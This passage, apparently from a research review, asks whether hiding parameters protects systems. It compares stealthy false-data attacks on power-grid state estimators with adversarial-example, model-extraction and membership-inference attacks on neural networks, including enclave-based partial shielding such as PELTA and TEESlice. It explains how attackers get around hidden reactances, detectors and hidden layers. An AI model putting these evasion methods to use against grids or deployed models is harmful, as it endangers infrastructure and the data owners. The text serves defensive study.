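That was accurate enough for the attacks to work against DC estimation. An attack meant to make the angle at bus 15 look like 10° moved the estimate from 2.5° to 9.5°. Attacks aimed at angles from 0° to 26° passed the DC residual test between 93.5% and 95.3% of the time, almost as often as unaltered readings. When the control centre used AC estimation instead, the attack aimed at 10° still passed 93.6% of the time, but those aimed at larger angles never passed. The attacker had not altered the readings of reactive power, a part of the AC flow that the DC model leaves out. Du and colleagues consider phasor data easier to steal than a utility's network model, but the method works only where phasor instruments are installed.

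### Restricting access to the readings

If attackers can use recordings in place of the secret reactances, the operator has to protect the recordings too. Kim and colleagues recommend stronger encryption and tighter access control, in addition to measures that stop attackers from altering data. Li and colleagues add that withholding measurement streams helps only insofar as it stops an attacker from working out the loop equations.

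That condition gives a rough estimate of how much the operator would have to hide. An attacker who sees the flows on every line of a loop can learn that loop's equation. To keep all the equations secret in the 118-bus system, the operator would have to hide at least one flow in every loop, which takes at least 69 of the 186 line flows. This is fewer than the 117 reactances it would have to hide to protect every angle. But an attacker who can also read the meters at the buses could often calculate the missing flows, so the operator would have to protect those meters too.

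The control centre still needs all of this data, so withholding it means keeping it from everyone else. This is becoming harder because outside companies and cloud services increasingly process grid measurements.

### Detectors built on the grid's loops

The operator normally knows the grid's topology, which a blind attacker may not. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a detector that uses this advantage. It takes the loops from the network diagram, learns the relative reactances on each loop from past readings, and raises an alarm when new readings break the loop equations. It works without exact line parameters, which is useful because operators' models can be out of date.

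The researchers tested it against four kinds of blind attack, and the table gives the range of F1 scores across them. An F1 score combines missed attacks and false alarms into one figure, and 100% is perfect. The second detector also learns from past readings but doesn't use the topology.

| Test system | Loop-based detector | Detector without topology | Standard residual test |
|---|---|---|---|
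| 14 buses | 44.2–50.4% | 30.2–31.8% | 27.8–38.3% |
| 30 buses | 91.8–95.7% | 57.0–60.2% | 19.7–50.0% |
| 57 buses | 98.5–99.0% | 71.7–76.0% | 16.1–18.6% |
| 118 buses | 99.5–100% | 94.3–99.0% | 66.2–75.2% |

The topology helped most in the middle-sized networks. The detector did poorly in the 14-bus system, which the researchers attribute to the system's small number of loops. In the 118-bus system, even the detector without topology came close to a perfect score.

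One of the four attacks, which the researchers designed themselves, is a weaker test of the detector than they suggest. It pushes the readings further in the direction they already depart from the learned pattern. By the algebra of the residual test, this changes the residual, although the researchers argue that it doesn't. Only changes of the form Hc leave the residual unchanged, and a change at right angles to all of those is added to it in full. The detector's success against this attack is therefore unsurprising, but it did about as well against the other three, which came from earlier work.

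Any detector of this kind has a more basic limit. Like the residual test, it checks whether readings agree with one another around the loops, so neither can detect a false reading that satisfies every loop equation exactly. The detector catches blind attackers through their small errors, so it gives less protection as their estimates improve, and none against someone who has the true reactance ratios. The operator also loses its advantage if the attacker obtains the network diagram.

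### Changing the reactances, and hiding the change

A moving-target defence changes the grid so that the attacker's recordings go out of date. According to Li and colleagues, this works only if the change alters the grid's loops or the relative reactances on them. Raising every reactance in a block by 10% therefore achieves nothing.

The faster an attacker learns, the more often the operator would have to make changes. Control centres typically estimate the grid's state every few minutes. At one set of readings every five minutes, the 186 sets Li and colleagues used would take about 15 hours to collect, and the 1,000 sets Kim and colleagues used would take about three and a half days. An attacker might need longer on a real grid, where successive readings resemble each other. In the phasor-based attack, however, five minutes of data were enough for two lines.

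Each change also costs money, because it shifts real power between lines. Suppose 110 units enter the triangle at bus 1 and leave at bus 3. With the original reactances, 50 units travel through bus 2 and 60 go directly. If the operator raises the reactance of line 1–2 from 0.1 to 0.15, the split becomes about 46 and 64. If the direct line can safely carry only 60, the operator now has to use a different, probably more expensive, combination of generators. Smaller changes cost less but let the operator detect fewer attacks. The operator also has to buy and maintain the devices that change the reactances, and would need them on most of the grid's lines to protect every angle.

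The change is hard to conceal from anyone watching the meters. In the triangle, the same 110 units enter and leave as before, but the line readings have moved from 50, 50 and 60 to about 46, 46 and 64. These no longer fit the old loop equation, so an observer can tell that a reactance on the loop has changed. With one loop the observer can't tell which, but in a larger grid the combination of loops that no longer balance narrows down which lines have changed. Sun and colleagues proved that knowing this can be enough for an undetectable attack. A moving-target defence therefore works best when the attacker can't see the readings, but then the attacker can't mount a blind attack either. The defence is still useful against someone who has stolen an old network model but has no access to current data.

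### Whether reactances can stay secret

A line's reactance is hard to keep secret. To work it out, an attacker mainly needs to know the line's length and type of conductor. Rahman and Mohsenian-Rad point out that intruders and former employees can supply network maps months or years before an attack. Xiao and Weng name two public sources of topology data, BetterGrids and OpenGridMap, and note that an attacker may also infer connections from recorded measurements.

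Planners, neighbouring utilities and some companies in electricity markets need detailed network models, which include line reactances. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission restricts such information under its rules on critical energy infrastructure, but people who show a need for it can obtain it under a non-disclosure agreement. These restrictions reduce the number of people who have the reactances, but some people outside the operator still have them, and the operator can't easily change them after a leak.

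Current values are harder to obtain than approximate ones. Operators adjust transformers to control voltage, and each adjustment changes the effective reactance of the connection. Switches open and close, temperature and weather affect the lines, and new construction makes old maps wrong. Rahman and Mohsenian-Rad argue that for these reasons a realistic attacker nearly always has incomplete information. These changes give the grid a weak, unplanned moving-target defence, though they follow operating needs and may leave many lines untouched for long periods.

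### What the test systems leave out

The simulations show that keeping reactances secret is not enough to stop an attacker who has good recordings, but they are much weaker evidence about how often a real attacker would have them. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, describe their simulated attacker as a worst case, with plenty of normal data to learn from. They expect attacks to be less effective if the data are scarce or inaccurate, if the attacker can reach only some of the meters, or if the grid's operating conditions drift.

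The simulated data are also easier to learn from because they are probably more varied than real data. Kim and colleagues drew each state of the grid independently of the last. Xiao and Weng started from a Pittsburgh utility's real demand records but then scaled loads and generation at random. On a real grid, demand in different places tends to rise and fall together, following the time of day and the weather, so an attacker would probably learn less from a recording of the same length.

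Learning every possible attack is probably also much harder on a large grid than in these simulations. The largest simulated network has 200 buses, whereas Kim and colleagues put the number of state variables in a real grid at around 10,000. At one set of readings every five minutes, collecting 10,000 sets would take about five weeks, and maintenance and outages would change the network several times during that period. A local attack like the one on bus 115 avoids most of this difficulty because it needs readings from only about ten meters, however large the grid is.

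## Theory: whether a neural network has anything like a hidden reactance

A blind attacker gets around hidden reactances by learning the grid's loop equations from recordings, but the attack must still satisfy those equations. Most attacks on a neural network have no such constraint, so hiding part of a network usually protects it less than hiding a reactance protects a grid.

### What the grid result depends on

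Bi and Zhang's defence depends on four features of a grid. The grid follows a known linear law, and its redundant readings have to agree. A stealthy attack must satisfy equations that contain the hidden reactances, and the residual test allows little more than ordinary meter error.

Many neural networks are also linear over small regions, because they use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a given input, this switches off some of the network's units, and the rest amounts to a chain of matrix multiplications. But the resulting linear law relates the input to the output score and doesn't restrict the input. Real power flows must satisfy the loop equations, whereas any 3,072 numbers within the brightness range make a valid colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

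Photographs have some redundancy because neighbouring pixels usually look alike. No exact equation connects them, though, so a defender can only compare an image with what is typical. Attackers can use the same regularity. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) found that gradients also tend to be similar at neighbouring pixels, and used this to estimate the gradients from fewer queries.

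Exact equations relate each layer's values in a neural network to those of the layer before, but they don't expose an adversarial example. The attacker alters the image before the network runs, so the internal values computed from it still satisfy those equations. A grid attacker, by contrast, alters readings after the physical flows have produced them, and so has to imitate what the physics would have produced.

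A defender can add a separate detector, but this doesn't make up for the missing redundancy. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) cites a 2022 result by Florian Tramèr that, with unlimited computing time, detecting small adversarial changes is as hard as classifying the changed inputs correctly.

### A linear classifier with hidden weights

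The most important difference is how precise an attack has to be. A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs shows this most simply. It computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂ + b

and answers "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Suppose all the weights have the same size, |w|, but some are positive and some negative, and an attacker may change each input by up to ε. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker reduces every input that has a positive weight and increases every input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by ε|w|, so together they lower it by 3,072ε|w|.

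If the defender hides 30 of the weights, the attacker can leave the 30 corresponding inputs unchanged and still achieve 99% of the maximum shift by changing the other 3,042. In the triangle, by contrast, hiding one of the three reactances was enough to protect an angle.

Now suppose the defender hides all the weights, and the attacker guesses each one's sign with a 60% chance of being right. On average, 60% of the changes lower the score and 40% raise it, which leaves 20% of the maximum shift. If the guesses are independent, the large number of inputs keeps the shift between about 16.5% and 23.5% of the maximum in 95% of cases.

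Whether that is enough depends on how close the image was to the boundary between the two answers. Suppose the inputs are brightness levels from 0 to 255 and the attacker may change each by up to 8 levels, a common limit for images of this size. Guesses that are 60% right then have about the same effect as a change of 1.6 levels by an attacker who knows every weight. They will usually succeed on any image that the fully informed attacker could move across the boundary with a change of less than 1.6 levels.

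The same imprecision hurts an attacker much more against the grid's residual test than against a classifier. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the attack and the right direction. A classifier's score responds to the part of the attack along that direction, so an attack with 20% alignment keeps 20% of the effect. The grid's residual responds to the part outside the space of consistent readings, which is 14% of the attack's length even at 99% alignment. If the false data have a length of 100 units and each meter's random error has a standard deviation of 1 unit, that attack adds 14 units to the residual and is almost certain to raise the alarm. At 20% alignment, it would add 98 units.

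### When hiding weights would matter

Hiding 30 weights would help if they determined most of the score. If each were 400 times as large as any visible weight, an attacker who left the hidden weights' inputs unchanged could shift the score by only 20% of the maximum.

Image classifiers don't seem to depend on so few inputs. Ilyas and colleagues set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and the rest at random, so about 60% were right. A single step in that direction made a classifier mislabel more than 60% of 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, a 2019 paper, tested three networks with correct signs only for the 30% of inputs that had the largest gradients. The networks misclassified about 70% of the images, so hiding the remaining signs would have helped the defender little.

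Both experiments used conditions that favored the attacker. On ImageNet, they allowed each input to change by up to a twentieth of the brightness range, about three times the limit that Fenaux and colleagues used for the same dataset. An imprecise attack would do worse under a tighter limit.

Secrecy also helps more when the attacker has little margin for error. Suppose even an attacker who knows every weight of the linear classifier needs 7 of the 8 permitted levels to change the answer. An attacker who has to guess the weights then needs 87.5% of the maximum shift, so about 94% of the guesses must be right. Training a model to resist adversarial examples can therefore make hiding its weights more useful. Hiding only 30 equal weights would still be useless, because the attacker could achieve 99% of the maximum shift.

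The linear example is a fair guide to how networks respond to small changes. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) examined untrained networks with one to six hidden layers. When a single step along the gradient could reverse the answer, the length of that step stayed roughly constant as the number of inputs grew, while the length of the input vector grew with the square root of that number. Networks with more inputs therefore needed smaller changes relative to the length of the input vector.

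The example is a poor guide to what happens when a defender hides a whole layer. For a given input, a network's gradient is a product of matrices, one for each layer. An attacker who knows nothing about one of them can't compute the product. Moving the inputs at random works poorly. In the linear example, it typically shifts the score by less than 2% of the maximum, and in the wrong direction half the time. But the attacker can usually make up for the missing layer with a model trained for the same task.

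### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early explanation for why this works. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), they argued that networks behave almost linearly and that models trained for the same task learn similar functions. The direction of a change to an input then matters more than its exact size, and a direction that fools one model will often fool another.

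*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) shows that when changes are limited by their overall length, an attacker who accepts a share α of the maximum shift can achieve it in up to 1/α² directions at right angles to one another. For a share of 20%, that is 25 directions. Two models can have several adequate directions in common even if their best directions are quite different.

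They counted such directions for networks that read handwritten digits. For two fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the first network, of which 25 also fooled the second. For two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, they found 15, of which only 2 also fooled the second. Spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, the changes would alter each pixel by about 18% of the brightness range. Changes too small for a person to notice would probably have fewer shared directions.

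Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries. In the direction of an attack, the average digit was 1.64 units from the first network's boundary, and the two networks' boundaries were only 0.32 units apart. Training the second network on adversarial examples increased the gap to 0.63, still far too little to stop an attack 5 units long. They concluded that some defences damage the gradient an attacker would use but leave the boundary roughly where it was. Hiding weights doesn't move the boundary at all, so it has the same weakness.

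Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved that linear classifiers trained on independent samples of the same data share adversarial directions with high probability. They extended the result to many two-layer ReLU networks. But Tramèr and colleagues built a version of the digit task on which attacks did not transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one.

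These results describe what the models have in common but don't fully explain why they share it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the similarity to the training data. In their account, images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. Training for accuracy encourages a model to use any pattern that helps predict the label, so models trained on similar data come to rely on the same fragile patterns.

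To test this, they slightly altered each training image so that a standard model put it in the wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. An image labelled "cat" might look like an ordinary dog to a person. They trained a new model on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection. It got 63.3% right when they had chosen the wrong classes at random, and 43.7% when they had given every image of a class the same wrong label, for example labelling all dogs as cats. Guessing would get 10%, and normal training got 95.3%. In the second version, a model that relied on the visible content would have labelled ordinary dogs as cats, so the new model must have learned from the small alterations. Types of network that learned more from such images were also more vulnerable to attacks prepared on the original model.

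Several later findings complicate this account:

- Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that neither transfer nor teach a new model anything useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile patterns are not the only cause of adversarial examples.
- *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that attacks transferred better from models trained to resist adversarial examples, up to a point. Such models should rely less on fragile patterns, so sturdier ones must play a part too.
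- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the fragile patterns were useful only to models trained with the same kind of objective. Attacks hardly transferred between, for example, models that learn from labels and models that learn by filling in hidden parts of images.

The last finding fits with that of Fenaux and colleagues, who found that attackers do better when their substitute model matches the target's defences. A defender may gain more by training a model in an unusual way and keeping the method secret than by hiding the weights of a conventionally trained model.

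Models differ much more in their internal layers than in their weaknesses to altered inputs. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared attacks that change an image with attacks that directly change the values in an internal layer. The image attacks transferred between image classifiers, but the internal attacks transferred little or not at all, except occasionally at the first layer. Two networks can represent the same information in different coordinates. In a layer with H units, two unrelated directions overlap by only about √(2/(πH)) on average, which is 3.5% for 512 units. An attacker who had to work in a model's internal coordinates would find them hard to guess. But users of a deployed model normally supply only its inputs, and every model for the task takes the same kind of input.

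### How many queries it takes to replace the secret

An attacker can also learn about a hidden model by querying it. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) proved a lower bound on the number of queries needed. They considered all the classifiers that the same training method could have produced from different random samples of data, and counted an attack as successful if it caused at least half as many errors as an attacker who knew the classifier fully could cause. If no single attack prepared in advance would succeed on more than a share q of these classifiers, the attacker needs at least about log₂(1/q) yes-or-no answers.

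When attacks transfer well, q is large and the guarantee is almost useless. Even if q is one in a million, the guarantee is only about 20 queries, although the true number may be much higher.

The same reasoning applies to a secret key. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) proposes a detector with a public design and a secret string of bits, and considers an attacker who treats the string as random and plans for its likely values. The secret gives little protection if a single input would pass the detector under most of those values.

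Some classifiers are much harder to learn about than others. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the most similar training example, so its boundary in one place reveals little about its boundary elsewhere. Głuch and Urbanke proved that, for this classifier on a simple two-dimensional task, the number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. If the boundary were a straight line, an attacker could find two points on it by repeated halving and work out the whole line, however many training examples there were. For a simple network that squares its units' values, Głuch and Urbanke expect the number of queries to be between d and d², where d is the number of inputs.

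A defender can make any classifier less predictable by adding randomness, but the proven benefit is small. Głuch and Urbanke's general method guarantees that an attacker needs at least k queries only if the attacker's changes are smaller than the distance between the classes by a factor of roughly k√d, where d is the number of input values. For 100 queries and 3,072 input values, this factor is about 5,500, ignoring a constant.

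### Secrets that provably stop an attacker

Głuch and Urbanke's attacker has unlimited computing power. Cryptography gives much stronger guarantees by assuming that attackers have limited time. Some researchers have tried to do the same for machine learning, but they have not succeeded for the networks that companies deploy. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes robustness to small changes as still far out of reach for large modern systems, and the theory needed to prove it as even further behind. The existing proofs concern simpler systems or artificial tasks.

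The closest match to a hidden reactance is a secret key for a Bloom filter. A Bloom filter is a compact table that records which items are in a set, such as a list of malicious web addresses. It sometimes reports that an item is in the set when it isn't, and an attacker can choose queries to find these errors. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (2014) proved that scrambling every item with a short secret key prevents this attack. The scrambling looks random to anyone without the key, so carefully chosen queries find errors no more often than random ones. If the key leaks, the operator can choose another and rebuild the table. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) proved similar guarantees for filters that include a trained model.

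Scrambling works here because the table only has to recognise exact matches. An image classifier has to treat similar images alike, and thorough scrambling would destroy the similarity it relies on.

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) protects a classifier with digital signatures instead. A signature is a short code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. In the basic version, a trusted party signs each genuine input, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. An attacker who alters the input has to forge a new signature, which would take an impractical amount of computing. Adversarial examples still exist, because someone with unlimited time could try every possible signature.

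In the full version, each input carries its own checking key, encoded so that replacing it means changing many bits. Anyone can create a valid input from scratch with a new key, so the guarantee covers only attackers who change a limited number of bits in an existing input. It also holds only if there is a strong form of one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. Garg and colleagues gave another construction for classifiers that cannot reject an input, but it works only for a specially designed task. They left open whether limits on an attacker's computing power could protect practical tasks such as recognising images.

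In the basic version, whoever signs the inputs holds the secret, and the classifier itself can be completely public. The scheme is therefore more like a tamper-proof meter than a hidden reactance. For example, a camera could sign its own pictures, which would stop someone from altering them later but not from putting a misleading object in front of the lens. Signatures would do little to protect a chatbot, because its users write the inputs themselves.

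Limits on computing power don't always help the defender. Two of Garg's co-authors had already proved that if the parts of an input vary independently, an attacker can quickly find an adversarial example by changing a small proportion of them. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) proved that a defence exists for every task of bounded VC dimension (roughly, a limit on how complicated the classifiers can be). It also constructed a cryptographic task on which one attack fools every defender with limited computing power.

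Gluch and colleagues proved that every learnable classification task has either a defence that works against all attackers who have far less computing power than the defender, or an attack that fools all defenders who have far less than the attacker. In the defence, the defender can publish the model and the method of checking inputs, and hides only the result of a coin toss. The toss decides whether the defender checks if a second model flags the input or if the two models disagree about its label.

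This is a tiny secret, but the guarantee is weak. "Far less" computation means less than about the square root of the defender's. A defender who could run 10²⁰ computing steps would be safe only from attackers limited to fewer than 10¹⁰, which a laptop can perform in seconds. At one setting given by Gluch and colleagues, the defence guarantees that either the model will answer at least 46% of the attacker's inputs correctly or the rate of flagged inputs will differ from normal by at least one in a thousand. An operator might need a very large number of inputs to notice such a small difference.

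Cryptographic hardness can also help the attacker. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient external filter can protect certain language models. They acknowledge that the models they constructed may be contrived.

Gluch and colleagues proved that, for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing text, a defender can sometimes do better by spending extra computation after seeing the input than by relying on any fixed, published model. They cite 2025 experiments by Wu and colleagues on language models that reason before answering. Longer reasoning made these models harder to attack when the attacker couldn't see the reasoning, but could make them easier to attack when it was visible.

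## Experiments that hide some of a model's layers

An attacker needs every layer of a network to compute its gradient. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) presents PELTA, a defence based on this fact. PELTA is the closest AI counterpart to hidden line reactances because it keeps a few well-chosen values secret and leaves almost all of a model readable.

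The method was designed for federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model. Each device improves its copy using its own data and sends the changes to a server, which combines them and sends the new model back to everyone. A dishonest participant therefore has a full copy of the model that the others use. They can use it to find adversarial examples that they then use against the other devices, such as stickers that make other people's cars misread road signs.

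One way to stop this is to run the model in an enclave (also called a trusted execution environment, or TEE), a protected area of a processor whose contents even the device's owner can't read. But the enclave on a small device may have no more than 30 MB of memory, while transformers, the networks behind most language models and many image classifiers, often need more than 500 MB. The defender can therefore use only partial shielding, running some layers in the enclave and leaving the rest readable.

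### Why PELTA hides the first layers

Suppose a network has two input pixels, x₁ and x₂, and its first layer computes

h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂

h₂ = x₁ + 3x₂

Suppose also that, near the current image, the remaining layers compute the score 4h₁ − h₂. Substituting the first two equations gives a score of 7x₁ − 7x₂, so an attacker can lower the score by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second. If an enclave hides the first layer, the attacker can still read the 4 and the −1 from the later layers and work out which changes to h₁ and h₂ would lower the score, but not which pixel changes would produce them.

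Hiding only a middle layer would not work during training, because each device must then calculate correct gradients for all its layers, working backwards from the output to the input. The gradients for the layers before the hidden one include the hidden layer's factor, and the attacker could read them in ordinary memory. *Pelta* (Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni, 2023), an earlier and shorter paper, gave the same reason for starting at the input. The argument is weaker for a device that only runs a finished model and stores no gradients, because hiding a middle layer would then also prevent the attacker from completing the chain of gradients back to the input.

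In a vision transformer, PELTA hides the steps that cut the image into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. In a convolutional network, it hides the first convolution and the operations attached to it. Queyrut and colleagues estimated that the hidden part makes up 1% to 4% of the two transformers they measured and less than 0.01% of two large convolutional networks. The largest hidden part needs about 15 MB of enclave memory.

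### How well the missing gradient protected image classifiers

Queyrut and colleagues tested seven image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. For each test, they chose 1,000 images that the model classified correctly and measured its robust accuracy, the share it still classified correctly after an attack. Most attacks could change each pixel by up to about 8 of 255 brightness levels on the CIFAR images and about 16 on ImageNet.

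The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for a large vision transformer (ViT-L/16), a small convolutional network (ResNet-56) and a large one (BiT-M-R101x3). Each pair of figures gives the robust accuracy without shielding, then with it.

| Attack | How it uses the gradient | ViT-L/16 | ResNet-56 | BiT-M-R101x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Gradient Sign Method | One large step | 57.2% → 99.3% | 23.9% → 75.6% | 84.8% → 90.9% |
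| Projected Gradient Descent | Many small steps | 1.2% → 99.2% | 0% → 81.3% | 0% → 74.1% |
| Momentum Iterative Method | Small steps that also follow earlier ones | 6.2% → 98.7% | 0% → 95.9% | 0% → 83.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner | Balances a small change against a wrong answer | 0% → 99.1% | 0% → 95.2% | 0% → 98.0% |
| Auto Projected Gradient Descent | Small steps that adjust their own size | 0% → 90.6% | 0% → 57.1% | 0% → 57.3% |

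The results on the other two collections were similar. Without shielding, these models had almost no resistance to the four multi-step attacks, which never left more than 6.2% of answers correct. Shielding made the adversarial examples harder to find but didn't remove them.

The sixth attack, the Self-Attention Gradient Attack, targeted a pair of models, a transformer and a BiT network. The defender picked one of the two at random for each image. An image that fools one type of network rarely fools the other, so this attack blends the gradients of both. Without shielding, it reduced the pair's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 27.2%. With both models shielded, robust accuracy was 98.8%, about the same as when the researchers added random noise to the images.

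Shielding only one of the two models worked badly. When the enclave hid the transformer's first layers, the transformer's robust accuracy rose to 99.2%, but the BiT network's fell to 0.3%, from 25.2% with neither model shielded, because the attack was concentrated entirely on the model whose internals were still visible. Similarly, an attacker on a power grid looks for a cut with no hidden line.

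These figures depend heavily on how the simulated attacker dealt with the missing layers. Queyrut and colleagues simulated the enclave by withholding the hidden values from the attack programs, which then took the gradient at the first readable layer and stretched it to the size of the image with a randomly chosen filter. This crude substitute did little against the transformers. It worked better against convolutional networks, where the remaining gradient still shows roughly which areas of the image matter. With it, the strongest attack fooled ResNet-56 on 43% of the CIFAR-10 images. The experiment therefore measures the protection the hidden layers give against an attacker who makes very little effort to replace them.

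### Whether the warning about masked gradients applies

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that depriving an attacker of gradients is a fragile defence. Some of the defences they studied included a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding numbers. Queyrut and colleagues explain that an attacker can replace such a step with a smooth function that gives roughly the same outputs, then calculate the gradient through the replacement.

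In those defences, the attacker could read the awkward step and knew what it did. An enclave hides the step, so the attacker has to learn a replacement by observation. Queyrut and colleagues expect this to be difficult because the attacker has limited time before the server sends out a new model and, they assume, knows nothing about the first layers in advance. They add that hiding more of the model makes the task harder, because training a replacement for a large part could take as much computing power as the whole federation has.

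These obstacles seem small when the enclave hides so little. The device's owner can choose the images that go into the hidden part and can read what comes out, because the output passes to readable layers. In the two-pixel example, seeing h₁ and h₂ for two different images is usually enough to solve for all four hidden numbers, just as two sets of meter readings revealed the triangle's loop equation. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of partial shielding in general, points out that an attacker can recover a hidden convolutional layer in this way if its inputs and outputs are unprotected. The part of a vision transformer that PELTA hides is just as simple, since it multiplies each patch by fixed numbers and adds others.

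Queyrut and colleagues argue that hiding two such operations together prevents an attacker from retrieving their values with certainty. The attacker can't be certain of each separate value, but needs only their combined effect. Similarly, a blind attacker on a grid needs only the ratios between reactances.

So the warning still applies when the masking is physical, although the attacker has to do some extra work. Queyrut and colleagues list a trained replacement as a possibility still to explore. They also mention that an attacker might borrow the first layers of a public model, and that the defender could counter this by training its own first layers. They say PELTA gives no protection against black-box attacks, including transfer and query attacks, because these never use the hidden gradient. They assumed that the enclave leaks nothing, and they have not yet measured how much shielding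 would slow training.

### The last layer and training-data privacy

PELTA's experiments tested evasion, in which an attacker tries to make the model give wrong answers. Other researchers hide part of a model to keep its training data private or to prevent theft of the model, and the best layers to hide are different for those goals.

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi et al., 2020) studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model was trained on hospital patients' records, membership could reveal that someone had been a patient. The attack works because models tend to respond differently to training examples than to new ones. AlexNet, one of the networks in the study, classified 97% of its CIFAR-100 training images correctly but only 44% of new images, so it had memorised a great deal.

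With no layers hidden, 84.7% of the images that the attacker judged to be in AlexNet's training data were in it. Hiding only the last layer cut this to 51.1%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. Doing the same in a much deeper network cut it from 88.3% to 50.6%. Hiding the first layers made no significant difference.

Mo and colleagues attribute this to what the layers learn. The first layers respond to general features such as colours, which are useful for almost any image, while the last layers respond to details of the task and hold more information about the particular training images. The final output is the most revealing because it shows how confident the model is.

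The system also ran on a real circuit board comparable to a phone. Hiding the last layer increased processing time by about 3% when the model classified images, and its accuracy did not change.

Hiding the last layer would probably do little against evasion, because an attacker could still read all the earlier layers and train a new last layer to match the labels that the model returns. Hiding the first layers can help protect users' privacy. When someone sends a photograph to a model in the cloud, the outputs of the early layers can still contain enough detail to reconstruct it, so several systems run those layers in an enclave on the server. A grid operator chooses which reactances to hide according to which buses need protection, but a model's owner has to choose layers according to the attack, because a choice that stops one attack may do nothing against another.

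### Attackers who start from a public model

Most of these defences assume that an attacker has no good replacement for the hidden part. That assumption has become less realistic, because developers often fine-tune a public model (train it further on their own data), and an attacker can download the same public model.

Li and colleagues tested five partial-shielding schemes against attackers of this kind. Each attacker took a public model with the same architecture as the target, copied in all the weights that the scheme left readable, and trained the result on the target's answers to queries. The number of queries was less than 1% of the number of training examples. Li and colleagues then measured how accurate the stolen copy was and how well the attacker could use it to infer whether an example was in the target's training data. They tested each scheme in 20 cases, pairing each of five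 networks with each of four image collections.

The table gives the attacker's average results as multiples of what the attacker achieved when the enclave hid the whole model and returned only labels. A scheme that worked as well as full shielding would score 1.

| Scheme | What the enclave hides | Accuracy of stolen copy | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shielding | Nothing | 4.57 | 1.37 |
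| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 4.27 | 1.28 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.10 | 1.32 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 3.85 | 1.25 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 4.20 | 1.16 |
| ShadowNet | The nonlinear steps, with the other layers disguised | 4.56 | 1.36 |

Guessing membership is right half the time, so the membership multiples cannot exceed 2, and a multiple of 1.28 means the attacker was right in about 64% of cases. Mo and colleagues found that hiding the last layer reduced their attacker to guessing. They gave that attacker a generous half of the data for training the attack, but it did not rebuild the missing layer. The attackers in the later study rebuilt it, and most of the protection disappeared.

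Some of the results behind these averages differ widely. With Magnitude, the stolen copy of the ResNet34 network was only 14.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, almost matching full shielding, but the copy of the similar ResNet18 was 89.9% accurate on the same images. Li and colleagues found that how much a defender has to hide depends on the model and the data, and that determining it by experiment for every combination would take too much work.

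They traced the weakness to developers fine-tuning a model before deciding what to hide. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so by then private information has spread everywhere. With their system, TEESlice, the developer chooses the hidden parts before training. It leaves a public model unchanged, adds small new parts, trains only those parts on private data, and runs them in the enclave. Stolen copies were then only 1.32 times as accurate as under full shielding, and membership inference did no better than guessing. TEESlice needed about a tenth of the computation of the alternatives. Li and colleagues report equally strong protection for language models whose private training is confined to small add-on parts.

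TEESlice works because it keeps everything that distinguishes the private model from the public one inside the enclave. The earlier schemes hid only part of that difference and left the rest exposed to the attacker.

The study's main results concern theft and training-data privacy, but they also count against hiding layers as a defence against evasion, because anyone with a close copy of a model can compute the copy's gradients. Serdab hides the first four layers, in the same place as PELTA, yet the stolen copy of ResNet18 was 93.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.9% when nothing was hidden. The attacker had in effect replaced the hidden layers. If Mo and colleagues are right that first layers learn general features, those layers should also be among the easiest to replace with a public model's.

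Preventing theft doesn't prevent evasion. TEESlice leaves its public part readable, so an attacker might be able to use that part as a substitute model and fool the private model without copying what makes it valuable.

### Language models with disguised weights

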